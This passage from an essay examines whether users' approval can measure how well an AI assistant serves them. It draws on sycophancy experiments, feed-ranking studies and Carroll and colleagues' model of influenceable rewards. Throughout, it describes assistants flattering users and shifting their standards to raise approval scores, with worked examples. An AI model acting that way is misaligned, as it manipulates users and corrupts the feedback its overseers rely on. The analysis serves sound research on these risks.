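Some of the examples also make it unclear what counts as disempowering. In one, a user with a report due at five has not eaten, can't think straight, and asks the AI to "just decide for me". The reply labelled disempowering tells him to eat something, rest for ten minutes and then work for forty-five. The other gives much the same advice but asks which option sounds more doable. The preference model scored the directive reply higher, 0.838 against −0.139, and the user would probably prefer it too. Handing the decision back to him ignores his request. He delegated something small, for a short time and for a good reason, and the researchers' own definition doesn't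 count deference alone as disempowering.

### Experiments on flattering replies

Experiments that assign an assistant's replies at random can separate the effect of those replies from the kind of people who seek them, which isn't possible with observational data. Most of the relevant experiments concern sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with users or flatter them too much.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) first measured how common sycophancy was. They selected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong. Eleven models, tested between March and August 2025, sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

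They then ran two preregistered experiments, whose plans they had published in advance. In one, 804 people imagined themselves as the poster in one of four such quarrels and read an AI reply that either took the poster's side or agreed with the forum. In the other, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own lives with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to treat the user's actions as either justified or unjustified. The table compares the people who got the supportive AI with the rest.

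| Measure, on a scale from 1 to 7 | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Own conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 2.04 points higher | 1.04 points higher |
| Willingness to apologise, make amends or change | 1.45 points lower | 0.49 points lower |
| Rated quality of the AI's replies | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Likelihood of using the AI again for similar questions | 13% higher | 13% higher |

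People who talked with the supportive AI also trusted it more. The two groups described their AI as objective or fair about equally often, so many people with the supportive AI seem to have mistaken its support for an independent opinion.

The experiments show that people rate an AI that backs them above one that blames them, but neither experiment had a neutral condition, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from being backed. A person who has spent eight rounds with a critical AI may feel more at fault, and more inclined to apologise, than she would have without the conversation.

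Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Cheng and Lee, later added the neutral comparison in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. In their experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a flattering AI didn't make people blame the other person more than a neutral AI did, or make them worse at seeing the other side. This doesn't contradict the earlier results, which concerned people's own conduct and their willingness to repair the damage, but it suggests that criticism from the comparison AI produced part of the earlier effect.

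People sometimes prefer less flattery to more. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), participants judged five levels of reply to personal and workplace conflicts: critical, neutral, affirmative, sycophantic and "hyper-sycophantic". They rated the neutral or affirmative replies highest in quality. In most conditions they also found the most flattering replies less warm, although they tolerated strong support somewhat better in some of the personal conflicts.

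Participants in that study recognised the extreme replies as sycophantic, but Cheng and colleagues' participants mostly did not seem to see their supportive AI that way. Users' approval may therefore protect reasonably well against flattery they recognise, but poorly against agreement mild enough to seem like a fair opinion.

### Three weeks with a flattering assistant

Ibrahim and colleagues also tested the effects of repeated conversations. They randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a flattering, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. Those with an AI had twelve conversations over three weeks. The suggested topics were ones where agreement could do harm, such as neglecting sleep, ending a friendship or refusing to help someone.

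After each conversation, people who used the flattering AI felt better, found it more helpful and felt better understood than people who used the neutral one. They also intended more strongly to act on its advice, which was more self-focused and less considerate of others. Over the three weeks, they became almost as inclined to take personal problems to the AI as to friends and family. The gap between their inclination to turn to the AI and to friends and family was 0.37 points smaller on a 7-point scale than in the neutral group.

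They were less satisfied with their real social lives, at 5.51 against 5.70 out of 7. The difference is small, and the researchers had listed this measure as exploratory, so the result needs to be replicated. The researchers found no difference in time spent with others or in intellectual humility, the willingness to accept that one may be wrong.

If the drop in satisfaction is real, it shows that endorsement can fail as a criterion even when nobody's values change. A woman who enjoys her friends slightly less than she would have done has no reason to connect this with the assistant she talks to every other day. She can approve of each conversation and regret none of them, because she can't know how those three weeks would otherwise have gone. The researchers could detect the effect only by comparing hundreds of people they had assigned to different assistants.

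In another of their experiments, 500 people talked briefly with all three kinds of AI, without labels, and chose the one they would most like to keep talking to. The flattering one was chosen by 54.6%, compared with about a third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it had understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging AI more often said that it gave the most objective advice.

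A choice made after trying the alternatives is better evidence of what people want than a thumbs-up, and the reasons people gave make sense. Someone who wants comfort after a hard day may endorse wanting it, and a sympathetic assistant then serves her well. The comfort becomes a problem if she takes it as an assessment of her conduct. Another reason not to make flattery the default is that 227 of the 500 people preferred something else.

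These choices fit poorly with what people say they want from an AI. Ibrahim and colleagues asked 228 other people how much various kinds of support would matter to them, either from a person close to them or from an AI. Those asked about a person put far more weight on emotional support and reassurance than those asked about an AI, but there was no clear difference for practical advice. In a further experiment with 391 people, the flattering AI outdid the neutral one on emotional support and reassurance, but not on practical advice. It therefore did better on the kinds of support that people say matter less to them when they come from an AI. These were different groups answering different questions, so the results don't show that anyone acted against their own stated wishes.

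### What people click on and what they say they want

Research on social media makes that comparison more directly. Platforms often rank posts by engagement, meaning the clicks, replies and shares they expect each post to get. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023), a preregistered audit, compared Twitter's engagement ranking with a feed that put the newest tweets first. The engagement ranking gave more prominence to emotionally charged tweets that were hostile to the other political side. Users said these tweets made them feel worse about that side, and they didn't prefer the political tweets the algorithm chose.

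*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young adults, compared an engagement-maximising news feed with feeds built on what participants said they wanted. The stated-preference feeds differed from the engagement feed even more than a random feed did. Suppose, for example, that engagement ranking picks ten posts out of 100. Ten posts drawn at random would include one of those on average. If the ten a person chose for herself typically included none, she would be avoiding what the ranking promotes, and the ranking would serve her stated wishes worse than chance.

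Giving people what they ask for may have its own drawbacks. Milli and colleagues found that ranking by stated preferences would reduce angry and partisan content but might also show people more of what they already agree with. In the study of young adults, however, the feeds that participants curated exposed them to opposing views about as much as the engagement feed did, and gave more priority to trustworthy sources.

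For an assistant, a user's engagement is like the woman's betting record, and a stated preference is like her request for a block. The social media studies suggest that an assistant that learned only from her record could offer her more of what she would rather avoid. But a stated preference isn't always an endorsement either. A man who is content with football may say in a survey that he wants more foreign news because that sounds better. Better evidence comes from what people do when acting on a stated wish means giving something up, as it did for the people who set limits on their own social media apps. An assistant could offer the man a similar arrangement, with an hour of foreign news before any football, and see whether he keeps it.

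## How an assistant can produce the endorsement it is judged by

A woman watches short videos most evenings and wishes she read novels instead. She asks her assistant to help, and its developer checks its work by asking her weekly whether she endorses the way she spends her evenings. After three months she says yes. The developer's records would look the same whether she now reads every night or, after three months of talking to the assistant, no longer thinks novels are better than videos.

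### Two ways to get the same score

The problem arises in five steps.

1. The assistant scores well when the woman's evenings match what she endorses.
2. What the assistant tells her, shows her and leaves out affects what she endorses.
3. It can therefore produce a match by changing her evenings or by changing her standards.
4. A score that uses the standards she holds when she answers gives equal credit for both.
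5. If changing her standards is easier or scores higher, any process that favours high scores will favour changing them.

Dworkin's envious woman had a similar choice, since she could stop envying people or stop minding that she did. Unlike her approval, the user's approval is used to measure the assistant's work, so the assistant's score rises when the user lowers her standards.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than urging her to eat well. So the assistant supports her unhealthy eating. In the end Alice is truly satisfied and endorses what it did, though the outcome might have horrified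 her at the start.

Economists who infer people's welfare from their choices face the same problem. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, points out that an AI system can become very good at satisfying wants that it helped to create. People's choices are then no longer independent evidence of what is good for them.

### Manipulation, training and drift

Sometimes a person's standards change because someone set out to change them. A video company might pay the developer for viewing time, and the developer might instruct the assistant to mention how tired the woman sounds whenever she opens a novel. An assistant that can plan might also find this tactic by itself as a way to get a high score. Dworkin's condition of procedural independence would disqualify the resulting endorsement, but only if someone discovered the instruction or the plan.

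Franklin and colleagues argue that people have preferences about how their preferences form, as well as about which ones they end up with. The woman might be happy to become enthusiastic about videos because a friend is, but object to remarks timed for when she is tired. Franklin and colleagues therefore distinguish permissible changes of preference from manipulation.

Training on approval can have the same effect without anyone intending it or instructing the assistant to manipulate people. Suppose replies excusing a lapse get slightly better ratings than replies reminding users of their plans. Training will then make the excuses more common. If the excuses also relax users' standards, users will find more to approve of, and the ratings will rise again.

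Carroll and colleagues see this risk in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual method of training a model on people's ratings. People rate a reply after reading it, so a reply can get a high rating partly because flattery, an authoritative tone or an omission persuaded them that it was good.

Slow drift doesn't require a score. The woman might ask the assistant for summaries of long books and get accurate ones. Franklin and colleagues cite evidence that people tend to prefer activities they find easy, and that behaviour often comes before the preference for it. If she reads fewer long books because the summaries are handy, they will become harder for her to read. She may then like them less, and eventually think less of them.

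Asking her every day wouldn't necessarily reveal the drift. Suppose that each day her standards move 1% of the remaining distance from favouring novels to favouring videos. She probably wouldn't notice any single day's change, but her standards would have moved 63% of the way after 100 days and 97% after a year. A ban on manipulation wouldn't prevent this, because nobody has done anything that she or an outsider would call manipulative.

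### George's test for changes in taste

Economists usually take people's tastes as given and ask how well markets satisfy them. In *Preference Pollution* (2001), the economist David George asks instead how well markets shape tastes. He argues that they do it badly because they ignore people's desires about their desires, and that this is a market failure by economists' own definition of efficiency. His cases include gambling and consumer credit.

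In an article from the same year, *Unpreferred Preferences*, he attributes the failure to a lack of property rights. People have no recognised right to their own preferences, he argues, so by their own judgment their preferences improve too rarely and worsen too often.

An example with invented prices shows how this could work. An advertisement gives a woman an urge to bet that she would pay £50 to be rid of, and the bookmaker earns £20 from it. The bookmaker wouldn't run the advertisement if it had to buy her consent, which would cost at least £50. It doesn't need her consent, so it runs the advertisement, and the two of them together are £30 worse off. Good changes fail to happen for a similar reason. A bookseller might be able to give her a love of long novels that would cost him £30 to create and that she would value at £50. But if he can't charge her for the taste itself and would earn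 only £10 from the extra sales, he won't do it.

For an assistant, the test would be whether the user prefers to have the desires it has given her. This is a real improvement on counting clicks. If she watches more videos and enjoys them but wishes she didn't want them, the assistant has made her tastes worse, even though she clicks more.

But the test works only while her second-order preferences stay the same. Voorhoeve, in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, explains why by distinguishing a person's limited preferences, which compare situations while her tastes stay the same, from her extended preferences, which also cover which tastes to have. He imagines a woman who values only pleasure and plans a birthday dinner at a fish restaurant, but who comes to prefer steak before the day arrives. Only her limited preferences have changed. She still ranks everything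 by pleasure, so it is easy to say which dinner is better for her. This becomes difficult when her extended preferences change too.

An advertisement for betting mostly affects the desire to bet. An assistant that talks with someone every day can also discuss whether the desire is bad. When the woman who wants to read says she feels guilty about her videos, it might reply that people rest in different ways, that her guilt probably comes from school, and that critics once called novels a waste of time too. These remarks may all be true, and they concern her standards. If the assistant has also been finding her better videos, her desire for them and her opinion of that desire will change together. She may never have a desire she would rather be without, so George's test would detect nothing.

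### An illustration over 100 days

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate how large the effect on the score can be. If the assistant supports the woman's reading, which she endorses, it scores 5 a day. If it instead shifts both her desires and her standards towards videos, it scores an average of 2 a day for the first 30 days, while she still half believes she should be reading. It then scores 9 a day for the next 70 days, because videos are easy to supply and she no longer objects to them. By her original standards, an evening of videos is worth only 1.

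| Standards used for the score | Supporting her reading | Shifting her towards videos |
|---|---|---|
| Those she holds on each day | 100 × 5 = 500 | 30 × 2 + 70 × 9 = 690 |
| Those she held at the start | 100 × 5 = 500 | 100 × 1 = 100 |

The shift scores 190 points higher under one rule and 400 points lower under the other, even though the evenings are the same in both rows.

If the assistant could change only her desires, her original standards would still apply every day, and the shift would score 100. The assistant would then score higher by supporting her reading. Changing her standards as well adds 590 points to the shift's score.

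Which strategy scores higher also depends on the length of the trial. After 30 days the shift has earned 60 points, against 150 for reading, and it doesn't overtake reading until day 53. A developer who tested the assistant for a month would conclude that helping people read was the better strategy, but one who trained it on three-month totals would reward the shift.

The total of 690 also combines scores from what are in effect different judges. Someone with low standards gives high marks easily, so a 9 from the woman who likes videos may not represent more of anything than a 5 from the woman who wanted to read. Adding the scores assumes that the two scales match, and we can't tell from her answers alone whether they do.

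The developer could go wrong by using the user's original standards. Suppose she had instead begun by despising fiction and the assistant had gradually led her to love it. With the same numbers, her original standards would count that change as a loss of 400 points, though many people would think it was the best thing the assistant ever did for her.

### Why neither set of standards is neutral

Voorhoeve works through this problem with Paul, a struggling artist who could become a successful banker and acquire a banker's tastes on the way. Voorhoeve assigns 1 to the life Paul thinks best and 0 to the life he thinks worst. While Paul has an artist's tastes, he thinks it best to be a successful artist and worst to be a struggling artist with a banker's tastes. He values his present life at 0.8, which means he would be indifferent between keeping it and a gamble with an 80% chance of the best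 life and a 20% chance of the worst. He values the life of a contented, successful banker at 0.3, but if he became that banker, he would value that life at 1.

If we judge each life by the preferences Paul would have while living it, becoming a banker is an improvement, from 0.8 to 1. But this gives no weight to his present wish to remain someone who cares about art. If we judge both lives by the preferences he has now, as an artist, becoming a banker is a loss, from 0.8 to 0.3. But if we kept using those preferences after he became a banker, turning him back into an artist would count as a benefit, even though he would by then hate the idea.

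Averaging preferences over time has both faults. If Paul spent 30 years with an artist's tastes and then 10 with a banker's, the average would favour sending him to evening classes in art appreciation, even though he would no longer see any value in them.

Voorhoeve assumes that nobody coerced Paul or interfered with his ability to think. His tastes might have changed because of his friends or over time. The problem therefore remains even when a change satisfies procedural independence, so an assistant that never manipulated anyone would still need a rule about which standards to use. Voorhoeve suggests measuring welfare by a list of goods that people with different values can all recognise, such as health, leisure and the ability to develop the tastes one wants. The list would stay the same when a user's endorsements changed, but her endorsement would no longer determine what serves her.

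### A formal model of changing preferences

Carroll and colleagues built a model to study these choices systematically. It extends the Markov decision process, a standard model in which a system repeatedly observes the state of the world, acts, and receives a reward that depends on the result. Most methods of training AI to follow human preferences assume one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues allow many, in what they call a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. It has five parts:

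- S, the possible states of the world
- Θ (theta), the cognitive states a person might be in, which include her preferences, beliefs and emotions
- A, the actions available to the AI
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that the world moves to s′ and the person to θ′ if the AI takes action a when they are in s and θ
- R_θ(s, a, s′), the reward that a person in cognitive state θ would give to that step

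The transition function T covers the person's cognitive state θ as well as the world state s, so an action can change both. The reward for the same step may also depend on the person's cognitive state. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous when no policy, or rule for choosing actions, is best under every reward function the person could come to have. The designer then has to decide which reward function to use to evaluate each step.

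In their simplest example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. The first time it shows him one, he rates the experience at −100. But the experience turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later showing at +100. If the AI adds up the ratings Bob gives at the time, it breaks even after two showings and is ahead after three (−100 + 100 + 100 = +100). Over any longer period, its best policy is to convert him and keep him converted.

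Most people would say that Bob's later ratings shouldn't count. But Carroll and colleagues point out that the influence can seem welcome in a different story with the same mathematical structure, such as one where a patient hates his first physiotherapy session and values every later one. The designer can't tell from the numbers alone which kind of influence the AI is exerting, and has to make that judgement from outside the model.

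They define influence against a baseline in which the AI always does nothing. A policy influences a person if her cognitive states develop differently from how they would have under that baseline. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is best by that objective influences the person.

### The eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues then compare eight rules for deciding which of a person's evaluations an AI should maximise.

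| Objective | Evaluations that count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those she has at each step | Rewards changing her if her later evaluations are high enough |
| Final reward | Those she has at the end, applied to every step | Ignores all her earlier objections |
| Initial reward | Those she has at the start | Can hold her to views she would have outgrown, and can still reward influence |
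| Natural-shifts reward | Those she would have had without the AI | Gives up on helping her improve them, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those she has at each step, but the AI may not alter how they develop | Often leaves the AI with nothing it may do |
| Myopic reward | Those she has now, for the next step only | Still rewards influence that works at once, and makes the AI less capable |
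| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose the set, and it can still reward influence |
| ParetoUD | All those she could come to have, none of which may rate the result below doing nothing | Often allows only inaction |

In the reading example, real-time reward gives the shift 690 points. Final reward can be even worse, giving the shift 900 points if the woman ends up rating an evening of videos at 9 and applies that rating to all 100 days. Supporting her reading still scores 500 because it leaves her standards unchanged.

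An AI can have reasons to change the person even under initial reward, which looks safest because the AI can't raise its score by changing the evaluations that count. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate being one. An assistant that follows his initial preferences will encourage him to become a poet and then keep him at it, while he rates each step of his new life at −10.

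The result also depends on when the designer first measures Bob's preferences. If that happens after Bob has become a conspiracy theorist, initial reward gives the AI an incentive to keep him one, and to convert him again if he begins to lose interest. Measuring his preferences again later may not help, because a converted Bob will ask for more of the same.

With ParetoUD, the researchers try to allow good influence without defining it. "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability: a policy must score at least as high as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. Among the policies that pass, the AI must choose one for which no alternative scores higher under one reward function without scoring lower under another. Teaching someone to swim might pass, if she would be glad of it whatever she came to value.

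The rule can be very restrictive. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that without the assistant's help the woman would mix reading with videos, and would rate those evenings 3 by her present standards and 4 by the standards of someone who loves videos. The rule forbids shifting her towards videos, because that scores only 1 by her present standards. It also forbids supporting her reading, because that scores 5 by her present standards but only 1 by the video lover's, even though she has asked for help with reading and may never become someone who loves videos.

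Carroll and colleagues find that each of the eight objectives either permits unwanted influence or is too cautious to be much use. They use deliberately simple examples, which show that each objective can fail but not how often it would fail in practice. The objectives fail even though the researchers assume that the designer knows all of a person's possible reward functions and how they change, which is far more than real designers know. Better data about users therefore wouldn't remove the difficulty.

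### How far ahead the assistant plans

Limiting how far into the future an AI tries to maximise its score might avoid the problem, and a theorem by Carroll and colleagues partly supports this. The theorem covers cases with two possible reward functions, where the change from the first to the second is predictable and irreversible. If the long-run average reward after the change is higher than the best available without it, influencing the person becomes the best policy over a long enough period. In the reading example, the average is 9 after the change and 5 without it, and 53 days is long enough.

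No single planning horizon works for every kind of influence. A short one removes a system's incentive to influence people slowly, but it also makes the system ignore the later harm from fast influence. For example, clickbait gets more attention today but makes people trust a site's recommendations less tomorrow. A system that plans only one step ahead will always serve it, while one that plans further ahead can learn to avoid it.

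Carroll and colleagues also match the objectives to existing systems, but warn that each match depends on simplifications. Recommender systems trained on clicks over time come closest to real-time reward, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Training a chat model on people's ratings of finished replies resembles final reward, and is also myopic if each reply counts separately. If developers trained assistants on satisfaction over months, the incentive to shift someone's standards over that time would grow.

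### What the model leaves out

The model can't directly represent George's test. Its reward functions rate steps in the world, but they can't explicitly rate a change from one reward function to another. The woman's wish not to become someone who prefers videos therefore appears only indirectly, in the low ratings she gives to evenings of watching them. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a later version could let people evaluate such changes explicitly.

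That would improve the model, which could then distinguish the physiotherapy patient, who may welcome the change in himself, from Bob, who doesn't. But a person's preferences about their own preferences would be part of their cognitive state, so the assistant's actions could alter them too.

The model also counts as a change of reward function any change that the designer's learning method can't distinguish from one. A man who has just eaten breakfast will turn down a second one, and a crude method would record this as a new preference. With endorsements, the designer could mistake a change in circumstances for a change in standards, or the reverse. For example, the woman might rate videos higher in a stressful month even though her standards haven't changed.

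Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic because people help one another acceptably without a theory of changing selves. This suggests that an assistant doesn't need a perfect objective either. But a friend who helps someone read more usually has her own opinions about reading and, unlike an assistant, hasn't been trained on thousands of people's ratings to behave in ways they approve of.

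### What persuasion experiments can show about endorsement

The argument so far assumes that assistants can change what people endorse. In the experiments with flattering AI, conversation changed related attitudes, such as how sure people were that they had been right in a quarrel. The experiments did not show whether people came to approve of different desires.

Opinions, actions and endorsements can change separately. Someone may change her opinion of a tax without changing anything she wants for herself. A man who gives £20 to charity after a moving conversation has acted on a desire, but the next day he may wish he weren't so easily moved. An AI could therefore be excellent at raising donations without changing people's second-order preferences, and George's test would still identify the desires they disliked.

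Persuasion can still change endorsements indirectly, because people endorse or reject their desires for reasons. If an assistant persuaded the woman with the betting app that her losses were trivial, she might stop disapproving of her urge to bet, even if they had never discussed whether she should have it. Endorsements are probably easiest to change when a person has few reasons for them or has never examined them.

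A direct experiment would randomly assign people to different assistants or to none. Researchers would ask them, before and some weeks after, how much they want something and whether they would like to go on wanting it. If only the first answer changed, people would still have an independent check on what the assistant had done. They would have lost that check if both answers changed together, and changed more than in the group with no assistant. But asking people whether they approve of a desire may lead them to form a view for the first time.

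### The view that endorsements always depend on influence

Hill (2008) opens a paper on preferences with a joke about a baseball umpire who says of pitches that "they ain't nothing till I call them". If preferences likewise don't exist until a person expresses them, there may be no original endorsement for an assistant to corrupt.

Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, develops this idea into an account of authenticity. He argues that people become who they are partly through other people's recommendations, such as the books their friends urge them to read and the careers their relatives think would suit them. He thinks people also need to learn what suits them, so they don't invent their desires from nothing. But he denies that looking inward is the only way to learn this, or always the best.

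One of his examples is a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents. Her frustration might take shape only when a colleague asks whether she always saw herself as a lawyer. Thinking about the question leads her to want to be a painter and to endorse that desire. The colleague helped produce her endorsement, but it would be odd to call it less hers for that reason.

Brown thinks algorithms can play the same role as the colleague. He describes the BBC journalist Ellie House, who realised she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters. The philosopher Casey Doyle argues that people who let an algorithm tell them what is in their minds give up making up their own minds. Brown replies that House didn't do this, because the recommendations raised a question that she answered herself.

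If Brown is right, nobody can demand that an assistant leave its user's endorsements unchanged. An assistant that showed people only what they already approved of would also deprive them of discoveries like House's. Brown notes that she would probably never have asked for the "sapphic" playlist that Spotify suggested to her. Carroll and colleagues' more cautious objectives have the same drawback, since they rule out improvements that people wouldn't have reached without the AI.

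However, Brown argues that current recommender systems frustrate second-order desires by design, because they rely on behaviour such as stopping at a video for twelve seconds, which reveals little about what people endorse.

People can also learn false things about themselves from recommendations. Brown imagines Farah, a Muslim woman who considers herself progressive but keeps seeing posts aimed at conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative, so she sees less of her conservative relatives and tries harder to surround herself with progressive friends. But the system may have chosen the posts only because she lives in Whitechapel, a part of London where many Muslims live, so she may not have the trait she changed her life to overcome.

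Brown writes about recommender systems, which supply films or posts and leave the viewer to interpret them. A chat assistant, by contrast, can in a single reply raise a question about who a user is, suggest the answer and congratulate her on having found it. Doyle's worry about deference is therefore more serious for assistants than it was in House's case.

Brown's account rules out one version of the circularity argument, which claims that an endorsement isn't a person's own if an assistant helped to produce it. The woman who wanted to read may have got her love of novels from a teacher, and after 100 days her love of videos might be just as much her own. But the argument doesn't depend on that claim, because it concerns whether her approval is good evidence that the assistant served her. The assistant could have earned the same approval by giving her a taste for anything else that was as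 easy to supply, so the developer can learn very little from its 690 points about whether videos were good for her.

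## Proposals to keep endorsements independent of the assistant

Any useful assistant changes what people approve of, if only by telling them things they didn't know. To leave the endorsements its assistant produced out of the score, a developer therefore needs a rule for deciding which of these changes to discount. Researchers and philosophers have proposed several such rules, which this section compares using two versions of one conversation.

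A man drinks most of a bottle of wine every evening and would rate his approval of the habit 6 out of 10. He asks his assistant about a letter from the hospital. In one version, the assistant explains that a scan found scarring on his liver, which will probably get worse if he keeps drinking. He hates the conversation, and a week later his approval has dropped to 2. In the other, the assistant tells him that he is a sensible man who knows his limits and has earned his wine. He puts the letter back in the drawer, and his approval rises to 8.

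Suppose his approval would have stayed at 6 without any assistant, and would have settled at 1 given unlimited time to read, think and talk to doctors. All these figures are invented.

| Assistant | His approval afterwards | Distance from 6 (no assistant) | Distance from 1 (long reflection) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains the scan | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Flatters him | 8 | 2 | 7 |

### Comparing him with a man who had no assistant

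The simplest rule penalises an AI for any difference between what a person wants and what they would have wanted if the AI had done nothing. Max Harms, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggested this in *Formal Faux Corrigibility* (2024) as a stopgap, because he didn't know how to define the difference between good counsel and manipulation. He conceded that it would discourage an AI even from talking about the history of philosophy.

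Micah Carroll and three co-authors had already developed a related method for recommender systems in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). They trained a model on records of users' past interactions to predict, before deployment, how a new recommender would change people's preferences. They then penalised the recommender for causing changes outside a "safe" set, which could consist of the changes that would have happened without its interference. In their simulations, recommenders trained this way avoided manipulating users and still held their attention. Because the users were simulated, the results show that the method can work, but not how well it would predict changes in real people's preferences.

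The rule gives the wrong result in the case of the man with the letter. It penalises the explanation by 4 and the flattery by 2, and it would rank an assistant that kept quiet above both.

In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, a post online by May 2026, Steven Byrnes objects to Harms's rule by pointing out that even plainly true information can change what a person wants. Harms replied in the comments that he meant only terminal values, the things a person wants for their own sake. An AI following his rule could tell him that a shop was closed, which would change his plan to go there, but it could not change how much he cares about pigs by telling him harrowing stories about their suffering.

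With this amendment, the explanation probably passes. The man may always have preferred a long life without wine to a short one with it, and he has now learned which he was heading for. If so, his approval of drinking fell by 4 points without any change in his terminal values. But the flattery may pass too. If the compliments led him to believe that he could handle his drink, they changed a belief, not his values. The amendment therefore needs to be paired with a rule against misleading people. A ban on false statements wouldn't be enough, because flattery can mislead without them.

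Under the amendment, the assistant would also have to avoid the subject of how a farm treats its pigs, even though someone who learned about it might come to care more about the animals and be glad of it. Harms agrees that his stopgap is a bad one. Byrnes added a note to his post admitting that he may have overstated his objection, but he has no idea how to give such an abstract goal to the kind of AI he works on, which would have motives loosely modelled on those of the human brain.

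A baseline without the assistant also treats everything else that influences the man as harmless. If a wine merchant's advertisements would have raised his approval to 9 without the assistant, the rule penalises an assistant that helps him see through them and keep his approval at 6.

Designers must also decide when the comparison starts. If they restart it every morning, the assistant can change the user slightly each day and never incur more than a small penalty. If they compare the user with how he would have been after five years without the assistant, they need a prediction that nobody can check. Researchers can use a control group, like the one in the three-week trial of flattering assistants, to measure the average effect on many people, but not to learn what this user would have wanted.

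### Comparing him with a man who had thought it through

Byrnes considers a different baseline, the conclusion a person would reach alone with unlimited time and good conditions for reflection. An AI that moves the person towards that conclusion is giving counsel, and one that moves them away from it is manipulating them. This test correctly classifies the explanation as counsel, since it brings the man from 5 points away to 1, and the flattery as manipulation, since it takes him from 5 points away to 7.

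The answers depend on his reflection ending at 1. If ideal versions of him can disagree, equally careful reflection might have ended at 5. He started 1 point from 5, and both assistants leave him 3 points from it, so both would count as manipulators. Byrnes also wonders whether a person with infinite time to reflect would go mad, and how many people's reflection would end in true beliefs. He suspects that an AI with this aim would not accept correction from people as they are now.

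The rule also doesn't depend on how the assistant gets the man to the right conclusion. If it uses an invented statistic to frighten him into giving up wine, the lie still counts as counsel, because he would have made the same decision on reflection.

In the comments on Byrnes's post, the researcher Abram Demski proposed a test that does consider how a person came to hold an opinion. He starts from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's principle that people should ordinarily trust the opinions they expect to hold later. The principle doesn't apply to opinions they will hold when drunk, or after someone has deceived them about their own memory. Demski calls a change of opinion legitimate when the principle holds for it. Many people refuse heroin because, although they expect they would enjoy it and want more, they don't regard that change in themselves as legitimate.

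The man can apply this test before either conversation. He would probably trust whatever view he reached once he understood the scan, but not one he reached after an hour of compliments. Demski doesn't claim to have explained what makes a change legitimate, and expects the answer to be as complicated as human values. He has also been considering how to train a fast AI to predict what people would conclude after slower, more trustworthy deliberation, but he reported no trial of this.

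Another commenter described, with low confidence, a proposal from the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation. The AI considers every action it might take and the person's future self that would result from each. It takes an action only if those future selves, on the whole, like it. Each of them can ask an honest AI what happened in the other cases. The man who heard the compliments may be grateful for them, but he is only one of the future selves. The others can learn that the flattery harmed his liver, and most of them will oppose it.

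This is an ingenious answer to induced endorsement, because the self that an action produces can't approve that action on its own. But the result depends on how the designer weights the possible actions. In the commenter's example, one powerful experience would shift a person's sympathies towards cats by a full point, and no experience would shift them towards dogs. If the designer gives equal weight to having the experience and never having it, the person should end up half a point closer to cats.

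### An assistant that doesn't aim at his decision

A third approach restricts the assistant's aims instead of its effects. The assistant may give the man any relevant information, and he may change his mind as a result, but it must not choose what to tell him in order to make him want one thing instead of another. Byrnes thinks this fits people's intuitions about manipulation well, but he rejects it because he most wants advanced AI to discover important truths and explain them to people. He wants it to resemble a "disagreeable nerd" who notices where the listener is confused and works out how to correct the misunderstanding. An AI can't do that without caring what the listener ends up believing, and a change in the listener's beliefs will often change what he wants.

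The hospital letter illustrates the problem. An assistant with no interest in whether the man understood the letter could read it aloud once and stop. To explain the letter well, the assistant has to notice that he thinks a scar is something that has already healed, and find a clearer wording.

One commenter suggested that an AI could aim for people to understand the evidence and arguments fully without aiming at any conclusion. The assistant would make sure that the man could explain in his own words what more drinking would do to his liver, then leave the matter there, whether or not he decided to stop. This is roughly what patients expect of a good doctor, and it seems a sound rule when understanding the facts is clearly separate from making the decision, but the two aren't always separate. If a woman follows every step of an argument that gambling wastes her life and still disagrees,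 an assistant that keeps explaining until she gives in is aiming at the conclusion. Another commenter pointed out that a conspiracy theorist also wants his listeners to understand, and can't tell by introspection that he isn't the helpful nerd.

The rule about aims doesn't cover flattery that comes from training on users' ratings, because the man's approval of his drinking then rises only as a side effect. Designers could extend the rule to side effects, but they would have to measure how far his approval had moved and from what baseline.

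A further suggestion from the comments is to let an AI influence people only openly and with little planning. If it thinks a company's rules for its models are mistaken, it can leave a note explaining why, but it may not frame the whole discussion to produce the rules it prefers. Under this rule, the assistant could tell the man outright that it thinks he should stop drinking. He can discount advice he recognises as advice more easily than a careful selection of facts. The commenter accepts that AIs under this restriction would sometimes give worse explanations.

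### A history he could accept

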